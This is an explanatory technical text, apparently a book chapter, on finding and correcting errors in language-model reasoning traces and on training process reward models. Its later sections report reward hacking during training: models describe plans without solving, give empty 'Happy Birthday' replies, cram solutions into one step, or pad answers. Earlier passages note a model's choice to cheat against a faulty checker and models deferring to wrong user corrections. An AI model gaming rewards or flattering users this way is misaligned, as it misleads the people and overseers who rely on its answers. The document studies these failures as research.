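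Suppose we cut Ana's trace after step 1 and seven of eight continuations reach £12. When we cut after step 2, only one of eight does. The value has fallen from 0.875 to 0.125, so the method marks step 2 as the mistake. Cutting after step 3 might give no successes in eight, but the value would fall by only another 0.125, so the method doesn't attribute the mistake from step 2 to step 3.

Eight continuations are enough to show a drop that large, but a difference between seven successes and five could easily arise by chance. It takes nearly 400 continuations from each cut to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 55% to 45%.

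The compute required rises quickly with the length of the trace. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang and colleagues studied nemotron-3-super, which averaged about 154 steps and 13,000 tokens per trace on competition problems. Sampling eight continuations after every step would produce more than 1,200 continuations. If they averaged half the length of the original trace, checking one trace would take about 8 million tokens.

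Binary search takes much less compute. It tests the middle of the trace, keeps the half in which the value falls, and repeats. This takes about eight cuts for 154 steps, but it assumes a single lasting drop. Du and colleagues' smallest model, in thinking mode, usually drifted gradually towards its wrong answer. In such a trace, the search will still return a step, even though no single step caused the error.

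Sampling can also mislead in the following ways:

- **The model recovers.** If most continuations notice the £12 and fix it, the value barely falls and the false step goes unmarked. This is common: von Recum and colleagues inserted wrong steps into correct traces, and most of their models still usually reached the right answer. For someone who wants a better answer, missing such a step does no harm. For someone labelling false steps, as in automatic labelling for training, it is an error.
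- **Bad reasoning reaches the right answer.** Two mistakes can cancel out, or the model can guess. In *Reasoning Jury*, the judges flagged an average of about one flaw per trace even when nemotron-3-super's answer was right, though no person checked those flags. Pandit and colleagues object to process reward models on similar grounds, since they measure whether a step could lead to a right answer and not whether the step is correct.
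- **A true step lowers the value.** A model may choose a valid but difficult method and then fail to carry it out. The drop marks the choice of method, which may be worth changing but contains nothing false.
- **The problem is too hard.** If no continuation succeeds even from the beginning, the value is 0 throughout and there is no drop to find.

The method also does not account for intentions. Suppose the program that counts successes is the faulty checker that accepts any number from 5 to 15. The sentence "I will put 10" then raises the value of the prefix to nearly 1, so the sampling rates this decision to cheat as the best step in the trace.

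### How well people find errors

Even in short traces, people miss many errors. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, gave 125 people ten solutions each to school mathematics problems. The solutions had four to seven steps, and most contained a deliberately inserted error. The error detection rate was 73.5% for people reading plain text and 85.6% for those who saw the same reasoning as an interactive diagram, with each quantity linked to the ones it came from. The diagram group was also slightly faster, taking 57.9 seconds per solution instead of 64.7.

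More structure doesn't always help people find errors in reasoning. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six formats with 50 participants, again using inserted errors and traces of about four steps. People preferred formats that began with a plan or divided the problem into parts, but they located errors better in plain step-by-step reasoning. The preferred formats also led to more false alarms on correct traces.

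The two results are compatible because Zhou and colleagues kept the reasoning the same and changed how people moved through it, whereas Lim and colleagues compared different ways of writing the reasoning. A plan adds text that a reader must check, and it can make the reasoning look more orderly than it is. A diagram of the pen problem would have a line from "3 pens" to "£12", and a reader might see at once that a number of pens has become a price.

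*When the Chain Breaks* (2026), a paper on a tool for diagnosing errors, surveyed nine experienced users, and eight said they reviewed traces sometimes or often. But both controlled studies used traces much shorter than real ones. Zhou and colleagues' plain-text readers took roughly 12 seconds per step, and at that pace a trace of 154 steps would take half an hour. The actual time would probably be longer, because the reader of a long trace must also remember which branches the model has abandoned and which figures it has replaced. Having a model flag suspicious steps first would save time, but a reader who checked only the steps that Opus 4.6 flagged in Hard2Verify would miss more than a third of the wrong ones.

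## Correcting a step during a conversation

A user who has found the wrong step can explain the mistake in a follow-up message, edit the step and let the model continue, or interrupt the model while it is still reasoning. All three change only the text the model reads in that conversation.

### Three ways to correct the pen problem

For Ana's pens, the user might reply, "Step 2 multiplies by the number of pens in a group. A group costs £2, so four groups cost £8. Please recalculate the change." This method suits short problems, where redoing everything takes little work, and commercial models whose traces the user can't edit.

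To edit the trace instead, the user corrects step 2 and deletes step 3 before the model continues. If step 3 stayed, the model would have a finished answer of £8 in its input and might repeat it. In a long trace, it can be hard to tell which later steps depend on the edited one. Deleting everything after the edit is safest, though the model then has to redo some sound work. Editing is a good choice when the user controls the model's input and a long trace has a lot of good reasoning before the mistake.

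Interrupting means stopping the model as soon as "4 × 3 = £12" appears and giving it the right price before it writes step 3. Nobody would be quick enough to do this on a three-line problem, and on a longer one the model may notice the mistake by itself. An interruption is most useful when the model is about to act on the wrong figure, for example by paying Ana £8 from a till, or when it would spend another ten minutes working from it.

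### How specific the correction should be

Telling a model how to fix a mistake works better than telling it only that there is one. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had one model plant small errors in a strong model's answers to 500 difficult requests, such as programming, mathematics and logic problems. Some errors reversed a comparison or swapped one name for another. Two models then revised the flawed answers with different amounts of help. The table gives the share of planted errors each model fixed.

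| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None, only a request to improve the answer | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Elsewhere in the paper, Qwen3-8B's figures are lower, at 42.7% without feedback and 77.9% with the fix, but the gain is about as large. Gemini 3 Flash fixed most of the errors without feedback, so a successful second attempt doesn't show that the model used the user's correction.

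Feedback helps most when it contains something the model couldn't have worked out alone. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave models up to five attempts at a task and varied the feedback they got after each failure. One set of tasks tested specialist knowledge, and a grader marked the answers against a detailed list of requirements. Models that tried again without feedback fixed 36.5% of the requirements they had failed at first. Telling them that the attempt had failed made no real difference (34.4%), and neither did a critique from a model that hadn't seen the list (36.8%). A critique from a model that had seen the list raised the figure to 73.8%.

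In coding, by contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 17 to 26 points higher when it knew only that its program had failed than when it made the same number of independent attempts, because it could work out the cause. For the pen problem, "check step 2" would probably be enough for a strong model, since the price is in the question. If the shop had a discount that wasn't in the question, the user would have to tell the model about it.

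Users often can't supply that kind of detail. *Feedback by Design* (2026) describes people who struggle to say what is wrong with an answer and send requests such as "make it better". It also describes models that get stuck apologizing or fail to ask a clarifying question.

### Editing compared with follow-up messages

*Deep Interaction*, which Zhou and colleagues published in July 2026, directly compares editing with dialogue. The user edits the model's written reasoning like a document with tracked changes. A program then compares the original and edited versions and separates the text before the edit, the edit itself and the text after it.

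For Ana's pens, the program would cut filler phrases from step 1 and mask its numbers, put the new step 2 between double asterisks for emphasis, and remove step 3. (In a trace with section headings, it keeps the headings after the edit.) Masking the numbers is meant to stop the model from reusing figures it remembers. A second model, the "reprompter", can rewrite the result more concisely. Zhou and colleagues added it because a prompt that looked too much like the original trace could lead the model to repeat the same wrong ending.

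Because the edited reasoning goes into a new prompt, the method also works with commercial models where customers can't write the start of a reply, as long as the model shows enough reasoning to edit.

The largest test used STEM20K, a set of 20,000 hard questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. The model, Qwen-VL-Max, got both the answer and the reasoning right on 54.15% of them at the first attempt. One round of dialogue raised this to 65.18%, and one round of editing raised it to 74.89%. Dialogue therefore fixed about 24% of the failures, and editing fixed about 45%.

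After four rounds, dialogue had repaired about 57% of the failures, for a pass rate of 80.35%, and editing had repaired about 71%, for a pass rate of 86.69%. Much of the benefit of editing is that it repairs failures in fewer rounds. It also used about 40% fewer tokens, partly because the dialogue method sent the full conversation history each time.

The paper's largest gap between the standard editing method and dialogue after one round is almost 10 percentage points, on STEM20K. With GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7, editing led by 4 to 7 points. With the small Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on Chinese university entrance questions that include images, one round of dialogue reached 40.6% and one round of editing reached 41.8%. The 72-billion-parameter version of the same model gained 4.2 points from editing. A small model may be unable to finish the problem even from a correct step.

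It's not clear how much of the gain comes from the edit. Zhou and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time and measured how often the model got the targeted step right. Replacing the edited text with three rounds of conversation history lowered this rate by 10.89%. Keeping the edit but removing the text processing lowered it by 23.31%, and removing the reprompter lowered it by 17.57%. A user who changes one line by hand and lets the model continue gets the edit without the processing, so they may not see the same improvement.

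In most of the tests, a judge model made the corrections instead of a person. It compared each answer with a reference solution and wrote the feedback. Zhou and colleagues compared the judge with university students on 200 of the hardest problems. Within four rounds, the students had brought the tested model to a correct solution on 172 problems and the judge on 150, so using the judge doesn't seem to overstate how well the method works with capable people. But users who don't know the solution will miss many of the errors that a judge with the reference solution can find. Zhou and colleagues also ran each test twice and counted a question as passed if either run succeeded, which raises all the pass rates. The tested models are now old, and newer ones would leave fewer failures to correct, and those would probably be harder.

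Another of their comparisons suggests that having outside guidance matters more than the form it takes. All the methods started from a pass rate of 81.6%. By the fifth round, Self-Refine, in which the model criticises its own work, reached 90.6%. Interactive Reasoning, in which the model gets guidance step by step, reached 96.1%, and Deep Interaction reached 96.8%.

Editing may also help because a follow-up message leaves the mistake in the model's input. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) studied this in six very small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Gumaan altered correct tool calls to make them faulty, then gave every model the same transcripts, each containing a faulty call and its error message. This record made the models more likely to make the same call. Among four possible next actions, the probability of the failed call rose from 0.06 without the record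 to 0.54 with it. About 83% of the effect came from the mere presence of the call's text, and telling the models not to repeat the call didn't help.

When the models chose their own actions, deleting a failed call and trying again led to even more repetition, because it put the model back in the situation that had produced the mistake. Replacing the call with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect. The models people talk to are far larger than the ones Gumaan tested, and the copying effect weakened with size even in those tests. Still, the same approach is easy to follow. When editing the pen trace, the user can replace "4 × 3 = £12" instead of just deleting it. In a message, "a group costs £2" is probably safer than "don't write 4 × 3 = £12".

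### Whether the model accepts the new step

A model that continues from an edited trace may not go along with the edit. von Recum and colleagues tested how nine open-weight reasoning models respond to changes in their own traces. They chose 600 mathematics problems that all nine had solved, together with 231 science and 326 logic problems, and cut each trace at five positions, from 10% to 90% of the way through. At each position they made one of seven changes:

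- adding a correct step written by another model
- paraphrasing all the reasoning so far
- inserting random characters
- inserting a paragraph from Wikipedia
- adding a wrong step
- inserting a false mathematical fact
- inserting the start of reasoning about an unrelated topic

The original model then continued eight times from each altered trace. A model counted as robust on a problem if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer. Most models were close to perfectly robust to most changes, although the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, did noticeably worse. Changes near the start of a trace did more damage than later ones. Recovering from a wrong step also made traces about 9% to 32% longer than the originals for eight of the nine models.

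Models usually recovered by questioning the inserted text. In ordinary reasoning, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt about what came before. This share rose sharply after an insertion and returned to normal within about five sentences.

Paraphrasing did the most consistent harm, even though it kept the content the same. It removed phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and the models continued in the same confident style, with only about 8% of their later sentences expressing doubt. When the paraphrase came early, several models wrote traces about 60% shorter and got more answers wrong. This is a reason to change only the faulty step when editing a trace and to keep the untidy sentences around it.

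Deep Interaction removes some of those phrases and still improves results, but it starts from a wrong trace and has the model generate a new answer. In that setting, losing some self-checking may matter less than no longer following the old reasoning.

Models are good at rejecting bad insertions, but they might also reject good corrections. The experiment can't show whether they would, because every trace was heading for the right answer when von Recum and colleagues changed it. A model could recover by going back to the surrounding text, which supported the right answer. In a trace that is already wrong, the surrounding text supports the mistake, so the same habit could lead the model to reject the correction.

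In a more encouraging example, they inserted a correct step from another model into a 14-billion-parameter model's reasoning. The model began its next sentence with "Wait, actually, that's correct", explained why, and carried on.

The model may therefore keep a correction that it can check, even after questioning it. It can confirm that a group costs £2 by rereading the question, but it can't confirm that the shop raised its price this morning. If being able to check a correction does help, it would help for users to give the reason along with the corrected figure. This is partly a guess, and Tyen and colleagues' repairs of wrong traces don't settle it, because they put in steps that differed from the original without knowing whether the new steps were right.

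### Interrupting a model that is still reasoning

Models sometimes reject true information that they can't check. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, interrupted open-weight models during mathematics and programming problems. They altered a problem, for example by changing one of its numbers, and let the model produce a full trace. They then cut the trace at a chosen point between 10% and 90% of its length and inserted an update that restored the original condition. The model had to finish the problem with the updated facts. In the pen problem, the question might give the price of three pens as £3, and an update halfway through the trace would change it to £2.

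This tests whether a model can use new information. The reasoning before the update may have been sound, since it answered the question as it stood then. By contrast, a user correcting Ana's step 2 points to something that was in the question from the start, which is probably easier for the model to accept.

Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the update came late in the trace. The main reason was what Wu and colleagues call self-doubt, in which the model questions the update and carries on with the old facts. Self-doubt accounted for roughly 80% of the update errors when the interruption came 30% of the way through. In one programming problem, the original text allowed scores from 0 to y, and the update changed the lower limit to 1. The model went back and forth between the two versions, although its instructions told it to expect and use updates. The open-weight GPT-OSS models showed very little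 self-doubt.

Wu and colleagues then followed the update with a short passage in the model's own voice, which included the sentence "I have verified that the update is provided by the user." This removed the losses on the two easier mathematics sets, GSM8K and MATH-500, and reduced them on AIME competition problems and programming tasks. A paraphrase of the passage worked about as well. Continuing after an update usually took fewer tokens than starting again.

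Sending the update as a user message instead was slightly less effective, but still better than inserting it into the trace without the extra passage. Wu and colleagues tested only true and useful updates. The same passage would presumably make a model more likely to accept a false update too.

For a commercial model, the provider decides what an interruption does. OpenAI's *Mid-turn steering* explains how developers can send a message over a persistent connection while a GPT-6 model is working. GPT-5.6 and earlier models don't support this. Accepting a message only puts it in a queue. The server finishes the current piece of output and any work already running in OpenAI's own tools, then starts a new response that includes the message. If the model is waiting for a tool result or an approval from the developer's program, the message also waits.

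Steering affects only what comes next. The user keeps any text that has already arrived, finished actions aren't undone, and tools that have started keep running. Suppose the model has already used a payment tool to give Ana £8 in change. A message saying that the pens cost £8 can correct the next response, but Ana is still owed £4. If the model is partway through a stretch of reasoning when the correction arrives, it presumably finishes that stretch before reading the correction.

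A dropped connection can also lose a correction, because the queue exists only on that connection. OpenAI advises developers to keep a record of what they sent and compare it with the conversation history before resending anything.

*Beyond Model Scaling* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, a system called Think-with-Me that pauses the model for feedback at words such as "wait", which often mark the start of a new check or line of enquiry. A person or another model judges whether the reasoning so far is sound and complete, then adds feedback inside the trace, such as an instruction to continue, stop, change direction or improve a step.

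On AIME 2024 problems, with a limited context length, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 40.0% by itself and 73.9% with feedback from a larger model. But Wang and colleagues had first used reinforcement learning to train it to respond to such feedback. Without that training, it scored 33.8% with feedback, which is worse than with no feedback. Feedback also lowered the untrained model's score on MATH-500, from 84.1% to 75.2%. Feedback inside a trace may confuse a model that has never seen any, so part of the method's success comes from changing the weights.

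Yoo's *Co-CoT* (2025) also aims to let people and models reason together, using prompts alone. Zhou and colleagues object that it gives few details of its implementation and no experimental results. They considered having their own system pause after each step for the user to confirm it, but rejected the idea as too cumbersome for long problems.

### Accurate feedback that models fail to use

Even a correct and detailed message may not be enough. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten rounds of feedback on mathematics, science and general knowledge questions. To write the feedback, GPT-4.1 mini was given the right answer and, for some tasks, a full solution. It explained the error, and a filter hid the final answer if it appeared in the explanation.

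Detailed feedback helped greatly. With it, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME 2024, almost 27 points more than when it was told only that its answers were wrong. But every model stopped improving below the score it would have reached by using all the feedback, and most of the gains came in the first two to four rounds.

Flawed feedback caused some of the remaining failures, so Jiang and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini sort them by cause. Its labels matched those of human reviewers 96% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking, between 62.8% and 100% of the failures, depending on the task, occurred because the model didn't use clear and accurate feedback. The 100% figures include AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. On multiple-choice questions, models often went back to the same one or two wrong options.

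The cause is unclear. Jiang and colleagues found no consistent link with the model's confidence, the number of reasoning steps a problem needed, or how familiar its subject was likely to be. Different models got stuck on different questions. The best remedy they tried was to generate 25 answers and discard any that the model had already given. This raised scores, but they stayed below the target, and a user would need to know that the earlier answers were wrong.

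Newer models still have this problem. Yen and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 to examine 842 revised attempts and found that 44% dealt with all the feedback, 34% with some of it and 22% with none. In one test, GPT-5.2 played an adviser on part-time work, told to decline other topics. It answered a question about whether AI makes painting irrelevant, and the feedback pointed this out. It answered the question again in all four remaining attempts, changing only the job it recommended. Given similar feedback on the same task, Gemini 3 Flash began to decline the question by its third attempt.

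In coding tasks, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revisions were identical to the previous attempt, compared with 6% for DeepSeek V3.2 and none for Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash. How much a model gained from repeated independent attempts was almost unrelated to how much it gained from feedback, so a high score on an ordinary benchmark doesn't guarantee that a model will improve when corrected.

The feedback in both studies was about whole attempts, though Jiang and colleagues asked for comments on which step was wrong. Editing the step directly avoids part of the problem, because the model doesn't have to turn a comment into a change. It still has to build on the new step, and no one has measured how often the models that ignore messages would also ignore edits.

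### When the user is wrong

Suppose the model solves the pen problem correctly and Ana replies, "No, 12 pens at £2 each cost £24." A model that always followed corrections would tell her that she can't afford the pens. A method that makes models follow good corrections more often will probably make them follow bad ones more often too. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge in Deep Interaction that if the user's edit is wrong, the model may follow it and produce an argument to support it.

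Studies of users wrongly correcting a particular step are hard to find, so the evidence is indirect. The models that von Recum and colleagues tested usually recovered from wrong steps, but those steps looked like part of the model's own reasoning. A message from the user may influence the model more. In Du and colleagues' moral dilemmas, a hint in the prompt changed many of the model's verdicts.

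The model may also object without the user noticing. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), people read model responses to factual errors and then rated how accurate the original statements were. Among English and German speakers, only an explicit refutation reliably moved beliefs in the right direction. Among Chinese speakers, only a response that affirmed the statement and then disagreed indirectly had a significant effect. The responses were long and technical, which probably made the disagreement easier to miss. If Ana's model begins with "That's a good point" and mentions the price of a group in its third paragraph, she may well think it agrees with her.

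A user who isn't sure a step is wrong can ask a question, such as "Does £2 buy one pen or three?", instead of giving a correction. This directs the model to the doubtful step without telling it which answer the user expects. When the user edits a trace, it also helps to keep the original and compare the two answers, because an edit that makes a right answer wrong may look just like a successful repair.

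### Checking that the correction took hold

After pointing out a mistake, the user should check the step itself and whatever depends on it, because a reply such as "You're right, I made a mistake" shows only that the model has recognised the objection. If the model writes "4 × 2 = £8" for the pens but still gives £8 as the change, it has corrected the step without using the result. If it gives £12 but shows no working, it may have changed its answer only because the user objected.

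The rest of the answer needs checking too. Yen and colleagues found that many revisions addressed all the feedback but still failed because they broke something that had been right. This was common in tasks with many requirements and less common in coding. For a long piece of reasoning, a tool that marks the differences between the original and the revision would show changes the user didn't ask for, and would also show when a revision changed nothing.

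Developers who use a model to check corrections should ask it about the specific mistake. Don-Yehiya and colleagues selected cases where Gemini 3 Flash had fixed a planted error with feedback but not without it. When they asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which of the two answers was better overall, it chose the one with the fix only 54.6% of the time. When asked whether an answer had fixed the planted error, the same model agreed closely with human reviewers. General comparisons seem to favour changes in style over a small but important correction.

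Changing the numbers in the question is a good test of whether the model is using the corrected method or only repeating the corrected figure. Ana could ask about nine pens. The right method gives three groups at £2 each, so £6 for the pens and £14 in change. The old mistake gives 3 × 3 = £9 and £11 in change. Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test with corrected reasoning in the prompt. When they asked the same question again, the model was right 92.0% of the time with Deep Interaction's corrected reasoning and 61.3% with the full dialogue. When they changed the numbers, the figures fell to 58.8% and 27.2%. So a model that now answers the original question correctly may well fail on a similar one.

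## Turning judgements of steps into a reward

Developers who want to correct more than one conversation can train a process reward model on labelled steps and use it to score new traces. They can then use the scores to help choose between finished answers without changing the answering model's weights, or as a reward in reinforcement learning to update those weights.

### Labels from people

PRM800K, the best-known set of human labels, comes from OpenAI. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had a version of GPT-4 solve competition mathematics problems and asked people to judge its steps. They avoided the difficulty of dividing traces by first training the model to write one step per line. Each step got one of three labels:

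- **Positive:** the step is correct and reasonable, and it moves the solution forward.
- **Neutral:** the step is correct, reasonable and easy to check, but makes no progress.
- **Negative:** anything else.

Elsewhere in the paper, "neutral" also covers steps that are subtly misleading, or valid but unwise.

Labellers knew the right final answer but had no worked solution. Seeing one might have biased them towards its method. In most of the project they stopped at the first negative step. On the pen problem, a labeller would presumably mark step 1 positive and step 2 negative, and would never judge step 3. Stopping there limits the labelling work. A labeller without an answer to check against already has to look for the first mistake to decide whether a solution is correct, so recording its location takes little extra work.

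An earlier version of the task offered several possible next steps at each point and let labellers write their own if all of them were bad. Labellers spent much of their time on long, dull solutions, and this phase produced only about 5% of the data. Lightman and colleagues then switched to complete solutions and mostly chose "convincing" wrong ones, which ended in a wrong answer but got high scores from their current reward model. The reward model had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. In a simulation where a large reward model replaced the labellers, labels on solutions chosen this way were about 2.6 times as useful as labels on randomly chosen ones.

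Labellers had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions before starting the main phase, and they answered more test questions during it. After filtering, about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions remained. Even the remaining labels contain some noise, since a labeller could pass while disagreeing with the researchers on a quarter of the test questions.

### Labels without people

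*Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced the labellers with the sampling method described earlier, in which a model finishes the solution several times from each step. A soft label is the share of continuations that succeed. A hard label is 1 if any succeeds and 0 otherwise.

The earlier sampling figures for Ana's pens, from eight continuations per step, give these labels:

| Step | Human label | Soft label | Hard label |
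|---|---|---|---|
| 12 / 3 = 4 groups | positive | 0.875 | 1 |
| 4 × 3 = £12 | negative | 0.125 | 1 |
| 20 − 12 = £8 change | none | 0 | 0 |

One continuation noticed the mistake and recovered, so the hard rule marks step 2 as correct and step 3 as the error. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defends the rule by arguing that, in logical reasoning, a prefix from which a model can reach the right answer should count as correct. This assumption is reasonable for a model that builds on whatever it has written, but much weaker for newer reasoning models, which often go back and fix their own errors.

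When people checked a sample of Math-Shepherd's automatic labels, about 86% were right. If errors were independent, all the labels on a ten-step solution would be right only about 22% of the time. But automatic labelling is easy to scale. According to *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), the Math-Shepherd dataset has 445,000 labelled traces, about six times as many solutions as PRM800K.

Sampling labels requires spending on computing instead of annotators' wages. Labelling M steps with k continuations each takes k × M continuations. The binary search described earlier reduces this to roughly k × log₂ M by looking only for the first error. *SCAN* (2025) still identifies noise and the amount of computing required as the two main problems with sampled labels, and treats noise as a problem of learning from unreliable data.

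A third option is to have a strong model judge each step. Alibaba's Qwen team compared all three sources of labels in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). The reward model trained on 264,000 human-labelled examples was best at finding the first error in a solution, followed by the one trained on 860,000 model-judged examples and then the one trained on sampled labels. The human labels came from a different set of solutions, which may explain some of their advantage. The other two methods labelled the same data, and the judge's labels generalised better to hard problems, although sampling did well on easy ones.

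The ranking matters less for choosing between finished answers. Across seven benchmarks, the reward model trained on a judge's labels averaged 65.3% on this task, and the one trained on human labels averaged 64.9%. A reward model can therefore be good at picking correct answers without being especially good at locating mistakes.

Human labels record whether a step is correct, while sampled labels record how likely a model is to succeed from that step. *DuaShepherd* (2025) trains one reward model on each dataset, uses both models to label new traces, and then trains a single model with separate outputs for correctness and potential. On the pen problem, such a model could mark the £12 as false while still predicting some chance that the trace will reach the right answer.

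### Training the reward model

A process reward model reads the problem and the steps so far, and outputs a number between 0 and 1. The usual training loss is binary cross-entropy:

L = −Σₜ [ yₜ ln pₜ + (1 − yₜ) ln(1 − pₜ) ]

Here t runs over the labelled steps of a solution, yₜ is the label of step t (1 for right, 0 for wrong), pₜ is the score the reward model gives that step, and ln is the natural logarithm. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make L smaller.

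For the pens, suppose the reward model scores step 1 at 0.98 and step 2 at 0.10. With the human labels, the loss is −ln 0.98 − ln 0.90, or about 0.13. If the model had scored step 2 at 0.80, the loss would have been about 1.63, nearly all of it from that wrong score. Step 3 has no label, so it adds nothing to the loss.

The same formula accepts soft labels, and the loss is then smallest when the score equals the label. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) uses soft labels and argues that uncertain ones, near 0.5, influence training less. This is true while the reward model's own score is also near 0.5. The gradient on the model's output is proportional to pₜ − yₜ, so a label of 0.5 still produces a large gradient when the model has scored the step 0.98.

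Some methods need no step labels, which saves the expense of collecting them. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes PRIME, which trains a reward model only on whether final answers are right. It scores each token by comparing the probabilities that the reward model and a reference model assign to it. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* also learns step scores from outcome labels, on the principle that a solution is only as good as its worst step. Like an outcome reward, these methods wrongly give credit to bad reasoning when it reaches a right answer.

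### Combining the scores

To compare whole solutions, the developer must combine the step scores into one number. Suppose the reward model scores Ana's three steps 0.98, 0.10 and 0.95. The last score is high because the subtraction itself is valid. The table compares this trace with a padded version, which adds five steps such as "Ana has £20" that score 0.99 each, and with a correct solution whose steps score 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96.

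| Combined score | Wrong trace | Wrong trace, padded | Correct trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.093 | 0.089 | 0.91 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.96 |
| Mean | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Sum | 2.03 | 6.98 | 2.91 |

The padding doesn't fix any errors, but it raises the mean from 0.68 to 0.87 and more than triples the sum. A single trivial step is enough to put the wrong trace ahead of the correct one if the reward is the sum, while it would take 45 if the reward is the mean. The minimum doesn't change, and the product falls slightly because each added step multiplies it by 0.99.

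Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores, which gives the probability that every step is correct if the scores are treated as independent probabilities. They had the reward model choose among 1,860 sampled solutions per problem, and it chose a correct one for 78.2% of the problems. Using the minimum score instead gave 77.6%, and counting neutral steps as negative also made little difference. They noted that the product is slightly biased against long solutions.

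So either rule works for selecting an answer. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) tested their own reward model, trained on PRM800K, on 1,024 answers per problem from a small DeepSeek model. On competition problems, a single answer was right 42.4% of the time, the most common answer 57.4%, and the reward model's choice 62.6%.

The answering model in these tests isn't trained on the scores, so a padded solution wins only if the model happens to produce one. In reinforcement learning, the model gets thousands of chances to learn what the reward model scores highly.

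### How step rewards go wrong in training

In early results, training the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B with Math-Shepherd's step rewards raised its accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on school problems and from 28.6% to 33.0% on competition problems. These figures compare the model before and after that training, so they don't show how much better step rewards are than outcome rewards. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) reports that in earlier work, automatically labelled step rewards had an advantage of only 1% to 2% over outcome rewards.

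Part of the trouble lies in how reinforcement learning normally adds up rewards. The return of a step, which determines how strongly training encourages it, is the total reward from that step onwards:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward for step t, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. Cheng and colleagues' method, PURE, replaces the sum with the minimum. Every step up to and including the lowest-scoring one gets that lowest score as its return, and every later step gets 0.

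Their reward model gives wrong steps negative scores, so for the pen example it helps to rescale the scores to run from −1 to 1, by doubling them and subtracting 1. With γ = 1 and the padding at the end, the returns are:

| Step | Rescaled score | Sum | Sum, padded | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 / 3 = 4 groups | 0.96 | 1.06 | 5.96 | −0.80 |
| 4 × 3 = £12 | −0.80 | 0.10 | 5.00 | −0.80 |
| 20 − 12 = £8 change | 0.90 | 0.90 | 5.80 | 0 |

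With the sum, the false step has a positive return because high-scoring steps follow it, and padding makes the return much larger. When training compares attempts at the same problem, a padded wrong trace would beat a correct three-line one. With the minimum, padding has no effect, but the sound first step gets the same −0.80 as the mistake, so step feedback loses some of its precision. Cheng and colleagues justify this by pointing out that the earlier steps led the model to the bad one.

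To fit existing training programs, they use a smooth version of the minimum:

rᵢ* = rᵢ · exp(−rᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ / T)

The sum in the denominator runs over all steps, and T controls how sharply the weight concentrates on the lowest score. At the paper's setting of T = 0.1, almost all the weight in the pen example falls on step 2.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed within 25 updates when it was trained on the sum of the step rewards. The reward model tended to score planning higher than solving, so the language model learned to describe how it would solve a problem without solving it. By update 80, its average over five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. When the minimum step reward was used instead of the sum, training stayed stable for more than 200 updates and needed only about 30% as many updates as training with outcome rewards to reach the same accuracy.

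The paper reports a final average score of 49.3% for step rewards alone and 48.3% for outcome rewards alone, but the five scores it lists for step rewards also average 48.3%. A mixture, in which the model trained mainly on step rewards and a checker also graded the final answer on a tenth of the problems, averaged 53.3%. Nine-tenths of the mixture's lead over outcome rewards comes from one benchmark, AMC23, where it scored 82.5% against 60.0%. On the other two base models the lead was only about 3 to 4 points, though it was spread more evenly across benchmarks for the larger one.

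Even with the minimum, every run that used only step rewards eventually failed. At about update 270, the reward-model scores kept rising while the share of correct answers dropped sharply. The model had learned to reply "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. A reply without reasoning contains no false step, and the reward model, which scores each step using only the text up to that point, can't detect that no solution will follow. The minimum protects against padding, but it also lets a model score well by saying very little.

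Cheng and colleagues found another exploit while testing how to set the baseline, the average that training subtracts from each reward. One version penalised solutions with more steps, and the model learned to put its whole solution into one step. The reward model then had only one step to score, which defeats the purpose of step feedback.

Providing the correct answers for 800 of the 8,000 problems was enough to prevent empty replies like "Happy Birthday", which never match an answer. But when Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step rewards, the model began to produce long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer, and training collapsed within five updates. The answer checker marked these solutions correct, and the reward model's training data contained no such repetition.

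### Rewarding progress

Setlur and colleagues rewarded each step for how much it raised the chance of a right answer, rather than for being correct or for coming at a promising point in the solution. This increase is the advantage that Du and colleagues used to measure whether a step mattered.

If the chance of success before step 1 of the pens problem is 0.75, the soft labels give the three steps rewards of +0.125, −0.75 and −0.125. A line such as "Ana has £20" leaves the chance about the same, so it gets a reward of about 0. The rewards always add up to the final chance minus the starting one, here −0.75, so padding the trace with trivial steps doesn't raise the total as long as the estimates are accurate.

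The less obvious part of the method is that a different model should measure the progress. The training signal for a step is:

Q^π(s, a) + α A^μ(s, a)

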